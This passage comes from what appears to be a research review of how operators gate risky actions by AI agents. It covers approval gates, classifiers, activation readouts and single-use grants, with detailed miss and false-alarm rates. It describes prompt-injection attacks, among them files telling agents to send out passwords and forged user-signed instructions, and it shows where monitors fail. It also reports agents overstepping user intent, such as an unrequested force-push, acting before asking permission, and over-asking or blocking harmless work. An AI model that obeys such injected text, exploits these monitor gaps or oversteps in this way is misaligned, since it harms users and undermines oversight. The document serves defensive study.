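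But the monitor cannot detect whether anyone wants a deletion that the token allows. In 31 of 42 trials, an intermediary holding a valid token induced deletions within the token's scope. This is the confused deputy problem again, and a broad token creates more opportunities for it than a grant for one exact action.

### Who may set the facts that open a gate

A gate outside the model can still depend on the model through the data it reads. If it opens when a record says "recipient confirmed", its security depends on who can write that record. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, address this with a provenance rule. Their system hides each risky tool from the agent until certain facts are in place. Let *s* be the set of facts established so far, *R* the facts a tool needs in order to work, and *A* the facts that authorise its use. A risky tool can become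 visible only if:

*R* ⊆ *s* and *A* ⊆ *s*

For sending an email, *R* might contain a finished draft and *A* might contain a confirmed recipient. Under the provenance rule, only trusted steps may set the facts in *A*. A trusted step can be a user confirmation, a verification tool or a check run by the system. Steps that copy or summarise outside content, such as the body of an email, may set other facts but never those in *A*. If no trusted step can supply a missing fact, the system fails closed and asks for outside help.

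For the same reason, the gate should not accept a model's statement that the user has confirmed a payment. The model is summarising a context that may include an attacker's text, so the confirmation has to reach the gate directly from the user.

Iyer and Babu tested seven hosted models on 80 tasks, with three versions of a hidden instruction for each task. Every model made the targeted high-risk call in 25% of trials with a filter that ignored authorisation, and in none with the full system. The results are uniform because the researchers designed 20 of the 80 tasks so that the simpler filter would expose the dangerous tool too early, and a model cannot call a tool that is hidden from it. They then tested a simulated agent that obeyed every instruction it could, and broke the provenance rule by letting injected content set the authorising facts. The rate returned to 25%, the same as without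 the authorisation check.

Operators also have to choose the trusted steps carefully. Iyer and Babu specify that authorising facts come from verified metadata or explicit user action, but in the benchmark, reading a file sets "deletion approved" for it. An operator who copied that step literally would have a gate that opens as soon as the agent reads the file.

### The same request under a different model

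A rule that relies on the model's judgement can change whenever the model does. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) compared three models that were only instructed to seek approval with a system that enforces approval in code. In that system, a planner drafts actions, a policy gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny", an executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent cannot alter the gate, its policy file or the log. It can submit an action as a structured record with a named operation and full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. An unanswered "ask" counts as a refusal. Each approval works once, and only for the exact content approved.

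Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 disguised dangerous commands, 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. The three models judged 150 of these cases five times each, under a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

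GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, and Jing reports that it permitted 100% of the dangerous and disguised cases. Jing counts "ask" as execution, assuming that the agent approves its own requests, which suits an agent that works unattended. But the model asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its calls, or about 245 of 750. Only 150 calls involved normal operations, so at least 95 of the requests concerned other cases. If a person had been supervising the agent, those actions would have waited for an answer, so the 100% figure overstates the danger of a supervised agent.

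The other two models often asked when there was no need. Claude Opus 5 requested confirmation in 28.0% of calls for harmless operations and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. An operator who replaced Claude with DeepSeek would more than double these interruptions without changing the rules. Individual models were also inconsistent. Even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

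Jing then measured how many of the 117 disguised commands capable of running got past the system. Without a gate, 98.3% got through. A gate that checked the command text reduced this to 43.6%, and the full four-role system reduced it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits where programs can write, reduced it to 7.7%, so the final large drop came from the sandbox, not the separation of roles. These figures also count "ask" as execution. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. On the real one, 5 of 66 commands took effect (7.6%), but the simulation had predicted none of those five.

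Testing also exposed four bugs that design review had missed. One made the system refuse two kinds of request every time, which looked like strictness. Another let an approval be used more than once. Rechecking the approved file just before execution raised the block rate for alteration and approval attacks from 61.3% to 90.3%.

The system also blocked some legitimate work. In the simulation, 11 of the 54 normal operations were blocked, but five of these were reads wrongly treated as writes, which leaves six (11.1%). The gate refused none of the six. They failed because the sandbox allowed writing in fewer places than the gate's policy did, which an operator could fix by aligning the two. The 11.1% doesn't include interruptions, because a harmless operation that had to wait for a person counts as executed. Claude Opus 5, relying on the prompt alone, failed to carry out 1 of 30 harmless operations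 (3.3%) and let through 53 of 59 disguised ones (89.8%). Because the samples differ, Jing treats the comparison with the system as an indication of direction only. All the tests of the system ran on one Windows machine.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give broader evidence that models respond differently to the same rule. They ran seven models through 120 hazardous and 24 authorised scenarios in personnel management and server administration. They compared three conditions: no rule about pausing, a rule in the prompt, and a check that ran before each tool call. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of hazardous scenarios that ended in a block or pause, then the percentage of authorised tasks completed.

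| Model | No rule | Rule in prompt | Check before tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 87.5 / 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 | 75.8 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 45.8 | 81.7 / 62.5 | 90.8 / 91.7 |

The same prompt made GPT-4o stop carrying out almost all authorised tasks but made Gemini 2.5 Pro complete more of them. With the check in place, each of the seven models blocked or paused in 87.5% to 91% of hazardous scenarios. However, Llama completed fewer authorised tasks with the check than without any rule. There were only 24 authorised scenarios, so each one moves the result by about four percentage points.

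An operator who holds the model's files could keep using its judgement and retest it whenever the model changes, but a provider can change a hosted model without notice. A gate made of ordinary code treats the same proposed action the same way, whichever model proposes it. The whole system still depends partly on the model, because different models propose different actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's check also used a separate GPT-4o model to judge whether the user had given authorisation, so changing that model could change the policy.

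### Operator's trained confirmations

OpenAI's Operator, released as a research preview in January 2025, used a web browser on the user's behalf and relied on the model, rather than an external signal, to decide when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI trained the model to ask before finalising a purchase, an email or another action with outside effects. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, across 607 tasks in 20 categories, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that needed confirmation.

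To see what could go wrong without safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards, mainly the confirmations, reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

That is a large benefit for a method that leaves the decision to the model, and for ordinary mistakes, trained confirmations are clearly better than none. But at 92% recall, the model went ahead without asking in 8% of the cases where it should have asked, and nothing else in the confirmation mechanism would stop those actions. The 92% is also an average over 20 categories, so recall could be much lower in one of them. OpenAI does not say alongside this figure how often the model asked needlessly.

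The confirmations are also weaker against prompt injection, since the model that reads the hidden instruction also determines whether to request confirmation. In a test of 31 injection scenarios, the final model was susceptible in 23%, down from 62% without safeguards. OpenAI therefore added a separate monitor for injections and made Operator pause automatically on sensitive sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. That pause depended on the site and the user's activity, so it worked even when the model did not request confirmation.

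### A judge that reports its own uncertainty

Having a second model approve requests avoids some of these problems. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes an LLM judge for tasks that no existing rule covers. The judge receives the agent's goal and a list of tools with risk scores, drafts the permissions the task needs, and estimates its own uncertainty. If the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the request goes to a person. Otherwise the system approves it automatically.

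In one example, an agent plans to isolate a compromised database by changing the firewall, which has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10, and restoring a backup, which has a score of 7. The plan takes the higher score, 9.5, which is above the risk threshold of 8. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75, which is also above the uncertainty threshold of 0.6. A security analyst therefore has to approve the plan. A routine summary of sales leads, with a risk of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.10, goes through without review.

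The design's separate judge can assess new tasks that a fixed rule would not anticipate, and it is not trying to complete the agent's plan. A high risk score or high uncertainty is enough to involve a person, so low uncertainty cannot cancel a high risk score. Below the risk threshold, however, the gate opens if the judge is confident. The judge also reads the agent's description of its task, and Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could write a description that manipulates the judge. Anthropic reduces this risk in its own classifier by removing the agent's text from the input.

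Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's uncertainty from disagreement among several judges or repeated runs, which an operator can compute without trusting any model's account of itself. But their workflow also tells the judge to reflect on the request and estimate its own uncertainty, which is a self-report from a different model. They present no experiment and leave calibration and defences against prompt injection to future work.

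### An agent that filters its own plans

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fetch more private data than a request needs, such as a banking agent that looks up card details when the user asks only for a balance. In its SelfAudit method, the acting model links each planned call to the user's words, then drops the calls it cannot justify. The study's privacy score counts the categories of personal data exposed by unnecessary calls, so lower is better. The researchers tested the two steps separately and together on four models, with these results:

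| Method | Calls made per call needed | Share of needed tools called | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2.28 | 0.94 | 2.26 |
| Justification only | 2.42 | 0.96 | 2.46 |
| Filtering only | 1.74 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Both steps | 1.68 | 0.89 | 1.29 |

Writing justifications without filtering made the agents fetch more data. Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest that the models treated having a reason as permission. Together, the two steps cut the privacy score by 43%, mostly because of the filtering, but the agents also dropped more calls that they needed. The experiment covered only reading data in response to ordinary requests, so it does not show how well the method would stop a harmful transfer or resist an attacker.

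In a separate test, the researchers knew the right answers and so could write an exact list of permitted tools. This list brought the number of calls close to the minimum, and 95% of the needed tools were still used. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, excess calls rose roughly in proportion. Self-filtering is useful when nobody has set exact permissions, but it does not replace them.

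### Self-reports may add checks but never remove them

These results support an asymmetric rule. If the operator's signals and the model's self-report call for different responses, the gate applies the stricter one. With responses ordered from "allow" through "warn" and "ask" to "block":

final response = the stricter of (response to the operator's signals, response to the self-report)

The model's judgement may block an action but not authorise one. Suppose a new bank account triggers a request for approval. The payment still needs approval even if the agent says it is 99% sure of the payee. If the account is on the supplier register, the payment would normally run, but the gate can hold it if the agent says the invoice looks odd. SelfAudit fits this rule if it filters plans before they reach a gate, because it can only remove calls. The judge that approves low-risk tasks when it is confident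 does not fit, unless the operator has already decided that such tasks may run without a grant.

For the same set of proposed actions, the rule cannot increase the miss rate, because it never releases an action that the operator's signals have stopped. But it can raise the false alarm rate considerably. Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation on 28% of Jing's harmless operations. At that rate, if the operator's signals flagged 50 of 1,000 harmless actions, the model would ask for confirmation on 266 of the other 950, and approvers would receive 316 requests instead of 50. That many requests can cause approval fatigue, which would weaken the gate indirectly. An operator can limit this by letting weaker expressions of doubt produce a warning instead of a hold.

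The model's own judgement may also add little. If the operator's signals miss a harmful action because it looks normal, the model may miss it for the same reason. Training could make this worse. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that benchmarks and product measures reward agents for completing tasks and penalise them for pausing, so a model may learn to express less doubt. The operator therefore cannot treat the model's silence as evidence that an action is safe, or relax other signals because the model rarely objects. The agent's self-report can also sway the approver, who may allow a doubtful payment because the explanation sounds certain.

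## Which signals can trigger the gate, and how reliable are they?

If the operator can't use the model's assessment of its own action to trigger the gate, they need other evidence about which actions require a grant. This evidence can come from the proposed call, earlier calls, a second model or the activations of the agent's own model. These signals differ in what data they use, who can influence them and what they tend to miss.

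| Signal | What it reads | Who can influence it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The tool, its arguments and the operator's records | Whoever supplies the arguments or edits the records | A permitted call made for the wrong purpose |
| Count over time | The log of earlier calls | The agent, through the calls it makes | A single harmful action |
| Origin of an argument | The source that supplied or shaped a value | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Whether the user authorised the action |
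| Session classifier | In Anthropic's design, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user, and the agent through its calls | Consent that does not cover the action |
| Activation readout | Numbers computed inside the agent's model | Any text that changes what the model treats as authorised | Violations that the model treats as permitted |

### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

A fixed rule compares a proposed call with conditions the operator has written, such as "the recipient is outside the company" or "the amount is above 1,000 euros". Surapani and colleagues recommend that an email tool distinguish drafts from sent messages, internal from external recipients, and recipients the user approved from those the agent inferred. For a database tool, they would separate read-only queries, totals over many records and access to sensitive columns. Such rules take almost no compute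 to run, and the operator can test them before the agent goes live.

A rule is only useful if it is based on what a call does, because "run this script" looks the same whatever the script contains. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a security monitor that first translates each call into the capability it uses, its target and its scope. A deletion then counts as a deletion whether the agent uses a command line, a helper script or a built-in tool.

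Anthropic uses simpler rules in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks. The agent can read files, search text and edit files inside the project without a further check, partly because users can review and reverse project edits. Permissions that the user has already granted for narrow commands, such as running a code formatter, carry over. But auto mode drops permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket access to the command line, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the later checks. Anthropic concedes that any list of such permissions will be incomplete.

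Fixed rules reveal little about an action's purpose. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an email passes every check on its arguments even though its body contains customer data from a different task. Rules also go out of date. If a software update changes what a tool does but not its description, a rule based on the description no longer matches what the tool does.

### Counts over time

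Some harm only appears across several calls. An agent that exports 5,000 customer records one at a time is leaking data, even though each export may look routine. The order of calls can also matter. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but an email sent after reading the file could leak its contents. Surapani and colleagues therefore want gates to check the sequence, volume and destination of earlier calls. They reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls as one of the two main unsolved problems.

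The monitor built by Wang and colleagues includes a count of recent high-risk decisions in the session. Old decisions drop out after a set time, so one risky command in the morning does not affect the whole day. The count is one of six risk measures:

*B* = *w*₁₂₃ · max(*D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃) + *w*₄*D*₄ + *w*₅*D*₅

*S* = *B* · (1 + *λD*₆/3)

*D*₁ measures the danger of the tool, *D*₂ the sensitivity of the target and *D*₃ the danger of the command. The formula uses the largest of the three, because they often describe the same effect and adding them would count it several times. *D*₄ is the session count, *D*₅ reflects how far the operator trusts the agent and its environment, and the *w* terms are weights. *D*₆ measures signs of prompt injection and multiplies the score, with *λ* setting its strength, so suspicious text matters more when the action is dangerous.

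The score *S* mainly decides how closely the system reviews a call, but fixed rules can block the call at any score. Most calls need no review by a language model. Such reviews amounted to 13.8% of the volume that the first, rule-based tier handled, and the most thorough reviewer accounted for 1.37%.

On one benchmark, attacks through malicious add-ons succeeded in 9% to 15% of cases with the monitor, compared with 34% to 50% in the benchmark's published results for unprotected agents. Agents using the monitor completed 98.7% of a separate set of harmless tasks. These results are for the whole system, which also reviews each add-on before its first use, so they do not show how much the session count contributed.

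A persuasive document cannot directly alter a count of the agent's actions, because the count comes from the gate's own log. But a count cannot catch a single harmful transfer, and a limit of five exports an hour would allow 120 a day. It also produces predictable false alarms. An invoice agent that pays 60 suppliers on the last day of each month will exceed an hourly limit based on an ordinary week, unless the operator makes an exception for that day. Anthropic counts refusals instead of actions, and brings in a person after three in a row or 20 in a session.

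### The origin of an argument

The invoice agent's rule about new bank accounts depends on where the account number came from. This is sensible for invoices, but the origin of a value does not by itself show whether the user authorised the action. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up with a tool, so the number comes from the tool even though the user chose the recipient.

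Some security systems use a more general version of this signal, estimating how much each piece of text influenced a proposed action. They remove the user's request and the outside content one at a time and measure how much support the action loses. If the outside content supports the action much more strongly than the user's request does, the system flags a possible prompt injection. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of score can distinguish legitimate tool use from an attack.

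The researchers built 24 cases in which an agent sent money, sent an email, or added someone to a meeting or chat workspace. In one version, the user supplied a required value, such as Alice's account number. In a second, a legitimate tool supplied the same value, while the user's permission and the resulting action stayed the same. A third version replaced the action with an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to Mallory. The researchers calculated the influence scores with two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B.

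When the value came from the tool instead of the user, the authorised action's suspicion score, where lower means more suspicious, fell in all 24 cases with both models. The average drop was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. The unauthorised action scored lower still, by a further 0.53 and 0.46. So the score carries information about attacks, but on average a harmless lookup lowered it more than a real violation did. This was less consistent with Gemma, where the harmless change had the larger effect in only 14 of the 24 cases.

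No threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions. With Llama, a threshold of zero flagged 36 of 48 unauthorised actions but also 30 of 48 authorised ones. A threshold low enough to flag no authorised actions missed 75.0% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. The cases were constructed for the test, so these are not error rates for everyday use, but the same situation also occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. In 29 decisions from tasks without attacks, the user's request had the strongest influence in 75.0% of those where the user gave the value and 16.7% of those where the agent had to find it.

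AgentWatcher, a more elaborate system, had related problems. It uses a model to judge the most influential text against a set of rules. It flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but flagged all 48, including the authorised ones, when the text conflicted with it. In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on reduced successful attacks from 16% to none, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%.

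AttriGuard generates a reference version of the agent's behaviour with the outside content weakened. If the proposed call matches the reference, it runs. Otherwise it goes to a second review, which blocked 86 of 101 unauthorised calls (85%) and 112 of 169 authorised ones (66%). But 138 of 240 unauthorised calls matched the reference and ran without review, compared with only 70 of 240 authorised calls. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Measuring only the second review would therefore have made the system look much better than it was.

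### What happened after a block

Ahad and colleagues also let agents continue after AttriGuard had intervened, on 14 tasks with repeated runs. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised result they were tracking occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for that unauthorised action, and after 12 of those blocks the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine proposals for authorised actions, and the user never got the intended result in any of those cases.

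These are small numbers, and the researchers used only one fixed piece of conflicting text, but the results suggest that a block does more harm when it is a false alarm. An agent that was correctly blocked could return to the task, but one blocked by a false alarm had already proposed the right action and had nothing better to try. A gate that holds the call for an approver might have saved those nine tasks, because the approver could have released the original call. A weak signal is therefore more acceptable for triggering an approval request than for refusing the call outright, provided that the approver can handle the number of requests.

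### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

A classifier can consider the whole session and judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges calls that the fixed rules do not settle, including shell commands, web requests, the use of outside services and changes to files outside the project. When Anthropic published its results, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the company's own models.

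In the first stage, the classifier answers with a single word, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model examines the call again in a second stage, reasoning step by step before it decides, to remove false alarms. The second stage adds little computation overall because only flagged calls reach it and its input differs from the first stage's only in the final instruction.

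The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, not how it looks. It must assess the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and treat a chain of linked commands as one action. An operator can specify which systems count as internal, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. The default instructions contain more than 20 blocking rules, covering actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off logs. The classifier is also supposed to interpret permission narrowly. It should treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as approval, and anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

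The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes because the agent might produce a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Anthropic also removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. If a file tells the agent to send a list of passwords to a web address for "validation" and the agent tries to do so, the classifier can recognise without the file that the user did not ask for passwords to leave the system.

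Hiding the agent's text and the tool results from the classifier also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it invented. Anthropic tested other inputs before accepting this limitation. Including the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

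Delegation between agents needs a separate check. When one agent gives a task to another, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so a classifier that watched only the second agent would treat every delegated task as authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

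Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many overeager actions through. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The real miss rate could be higher or lower, and later versions of the classifier may perform differently.

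In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, although the user had not mentioned one. In other cases, it applied the user's earlier approval of a similar action to the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

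The problem may be hard to separate from the second stage's purpose, which is to clear false alarms. To clear one, the model has to find a reason why the action is acceptable, and a vague request or an old approval can look like such a reason. Single-use grants could avoid this. The classifier would judge only whether an action is dangerous, and the gate would check for a grant that names that exact action, so "Clean up the PR" would not match a force-push. However, the gate would also stop dangerous actions that the user had clearly requested in the conversation, and require a grant each time.

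### Why most alarms are false

If harmful actions are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be false alarms even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are harmful. With both stages, the classifier flags 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40, and catches 83% of the 10 harmful ones, or about 8. An approver would therefore receive about 48 requests, and about one in six would concern a harmful action.

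The first stage alone would flag about 858 calls, only 9 of them harmful. The approver would have to review about 810 more requests than with the full classifier to catch one more harmful call. That could be worthwhile if the harmful call were a large bank transfer, but only if the approver read the last request as carefully as the first.

In general, if a fraction *r* of calls is harmful, the miss rate is *m* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then:

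share of flagged calls that are harmful = *r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*]

The result depends heavily on *r*. With the full classifier, about 2% of flagged calls would be harmful if one call in 10,000 were harmful, and 68% if 100 in 10,000 were. The calculation also assumes that both error rates would hold for the same agent, although the false alarm rate comes from ordinary traffic and the miss rate from 52 selected actions. Operators should replace *r* and both error rates with figures from their own systems where possible. The harmful fraction, *r*, is the hardest to measure because it includes harmful actions that nobody has noticed.

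Using several signals together produces more unnecessary requests. If five independent signals each had a false alarm rate of 0.4% and any of them could trigger a request, they would flag about 2% of harmless calls, or 198 in the example. The extra signals are only worth having if they catch harmful actions that the others miss. An operator can reduce the number of requests by applying the less precise signals only to privileged actions, and not to actions such as reading a public web page, where requiring approval protects nobody.

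### Measurements inside the model

The agent's model may contain information about an action that its written answer leaves out. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested whether a gate could read this information from the model's activations. The tests used four open-weight models with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters and simulated tools, so no action affected a real system.

Their benchmark has 24 types of task, including data exports, access grants and backups. Each comes in two versions that differ only in the fact that determines whether a critical action is authorised, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket. The researchers recorded the model's activations after it had finished reasoning but before it wrote the tool call. They then fitted a readout, a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish unauthorised actions from other actions and from the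 same action when it was authorised. Without the second comparison, the readout might have learned to recognise exports, for example, whether or not they were authorised.

The threshold was set to flag 10% of authorised critical actions in the development data. On new tasks, it flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions. The AUROC was 0.941. It was higher for distinguishing violations from the agent's other actions (0.985) than from the same action with authorisation (0.916).

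Reading the text worked about as well as the readout. Across all comparisons, a simple text classifier had an AUROC of 0.934, and a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning had 0.944. Both did better than the readout on the harder task of recognising whether the same action was authorised, with AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.949. The readout also gave little early warning of violations, with an AUROC of only 0.58 just after the agent had read the decisive fact.

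The readout's main advantage is that it takes little time and computation. It uses numbers the model has already computed and takes 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor. The language model monitor read about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) for each action and took 33 seconds per call. An operator could therefore apply the readout to every action and keep slower checks for the ones it flags.

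Fayyazi and colleagues built a gate on this basis. The first time the readout flags an action, the system alters the model's activations to push it away from the violation and has it write that step again. On any later flag in the same task, the system holds the action and asks an approver. The gate makes this request instead of the agent, so the request always comes before the action and refers to the call that is waiting. In the experiments, agents sometimes carried out an unauthorised action and only then asked for permission, as if the action were still pending.

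The researchers tested the gate by restarting tasks from the point just before an agent had made an unauthorised call, using 100 such points for each model. They also used 200 points from authorised tasks to measure how much legitimate work the gate blocked.

| Model | Runs with a violation, without and with gate | Authorised work completed, without and with gate | Requests per authorised task |
|---|---|---|---|
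| Gemma-4 | 70% / 9% | 99.5% / 100% | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss | 78% / 60% | 93% / 93.5% | 0.015 |
| Muse | 35% / 20% | 100% / 99.5% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% / 7% | 95.5% / 95% | 0.045 |

Violations are frequent in this table because the runs start just before one. Between 2% and 13% of complete new runs contained a violation after the agent had read the decisive fact. The gate's benefit varied widely, and with gpt-oss, three-fifths of the restarted runs still ended in a violation.

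The approver in these runs was a simulation that applied the correct permission rule for each task. It never got tired or misread a request, so the results are closer to a best case than to what an office would achieve. On Gemma-4's unauthorised tasks, the simulated approver refused 29 of 51 requests and approved the other 22, which were allowed actions that the readout had flagged. The researchers also tried language models as approvers. When the models could pass unclear cases to a person, the gate kept its benefit and the person received 25% of the requests. This test used recorded requests, not live runs.

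Customers of closed models usually cannot use this method because it needs access to the model's activations. The readout and its threshold are also specific to one model, so switching models requires new training data and new tests.

Even with full access, the readout measures what the model treats as authorised, and the model may be wrong. In a separate benchmark, attackers hid instructions in tool results and signed them with the user's name. The models treated these as genuine requests, and the original readout did not respond. After the researchers refitted it on 29 tasks from that benchmark, the gate reduced the attack success rate on other tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. Like a written self-report, the readout depends on the context that led the model to propose the action.

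### When the gate's own data is wrong

A signal can work as designed and still let a bad action through because the record it relies on is out of date. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies a gate that approves a transaction if its risk score is low enough. The limit depends on which check produced the score. In the paper's example, it is 0.60 for a credit check and 0.52 for a sanctions screen, which looks for people and companies under legal restrictions.

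The gate receives a score of 0.46 labelled "credit check" and approves the transaction. The label is out of date, and the score actually came from the sanctions screen, which has a limit of 0.52. The score may also have changed since then, by up to 0.10. Either error alone would leave the decision unchanged, because 0.46 is below the sanctions limit and 0.56 would still pass the credit check. But if the label is wrong and the score has risen to 0.56, the transaction is over the sanctions limit and the gate should have refused it.

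Testing for each kind of error separately does not reveal failures that occur only when the errors coincide. In the example, every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 passes both tests but can fail in this way. CAGE combines every label the record might plausibly have had with the largest plausible change in the score. It allows the action only if all combinations are safe, and otherwise sends it to a person.

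Delattre and colleagues compared CAGE with an exact policy check on 10,000 records based on real card transactions. Of these, 6,032 looked safe as recorded but would be unsafe under some combination of plausible errors. The policy check approved all 6,032, by definition, and CAGE approved none. On natural traffic, the exact version of CAGE cleared only 57% of card transactions and 46% of decisions about server data without a person. Sending the rest to a person would require far more approvals than a classifier with a 0.4% false alarm rate would.

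The guarantee also holds only if the real errors stay within the assumed limits. Scores attached to the same card changed by more than 0.10 once the data was about 10 seconds old. As the researchers allowed older records, the share of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. They found rules of this kind in real use, including French income limits for social housing that differ by zone, but did not measure how often such combined errors occur in working agent systems.

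For the invoice agent, the equivalent risk is that the supplier register still lists an account the supplier closed last month. The operator can reduce this risk by having the gate reread the register just before payment and disregard entries older than a set age. Full CAGE-style certification makes more sense where a decision depends on a few fields and the operator can list the plausible errors in them.

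### Uncertain signals may only narrow authority

Since every signal can be wrong, the operator has to limit the damage an error can do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes letting an uncertain classifier reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. The system turns each user request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action the request justifies, the data it covers and the classifier's confidence in that interpretation. The system can use only the user's authenticated message to create the certificate, not attachments or tool results.

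Suppose a company allows an agent to read and export records, and a user asks for a summary of this month's records. The certificate covers reading and summarising, so the system hides the export tool for this request. If the agent tries to call it anyway, the system refuses. In symbols, the permissions for a session always satisfy:

*P*(session) ⊆ *P*(standing policy)

Within these limits, the system's response depends on the classifier's confidence. When confidence is low, the system asks the user to clarify. When it is medium, the system prepares a draft or calculates the action's effects without carrying it out. An action can run immediately only if it is low-risk and confidence is high. Deletions, exports and administrative changes need confirmation however confident the classifier is. The rule for the agent's self-reports thus also applies to the operator's own classifiers.

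Under this rule, a classifier error cannot give the agent more authority than the standing policy allows, but the agent may still exceed the user's request if the classifier reads it too broadly. In 306 trials with language models on artificial tasks, no unsafe action ran to completion. However, the system accepted authority beyond the request at a rate of 9% to 27%, depending on the model, always as a draft that had not taken effect. Unsafe drafts still take up a reviewer's time, and one could take effect if the reviewer approves it carelessly. Reading the requests more strictly removed these cases but also prevented much useful work.

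Other designs apply the same principle. In the monitor by Wang and colleagues, a language model can raise the risk of a call on its own, but it can lower the risk only with separately validated evidence for that exact action, and it cannot cancel a finding from a hard rule. Surapani and colleagues likewise use risk scores to require extra approval, but not to replace fixed prohibitions. Anthropic's second stage does clear flags, but those flags come from the same classifier's first stage, so an operator can treat the two stages as one signal with one pair of error rates.

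## How is a grant made good for exactly one action?

A trigger signal only makes the gate require a grant. If the person in accounts answers only "yes" to the invoice agent's request, the agent could later apply that answer to a different amount, another account or a second payment. The grant therefore has to describe the action so precisely that it fits no other, and the gate has to record whether the agent has used the grant. European rules already require this for online payments.

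### The rule for online payments

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs how banks and other payment providers check that a customer wants to make an online payment. The check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. Under a rule called dynamic linking, the customer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. A code for 4,800 euros to one supplier cannot be used for 4,900 euros or for another supplier. The provider must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering throughout the process.

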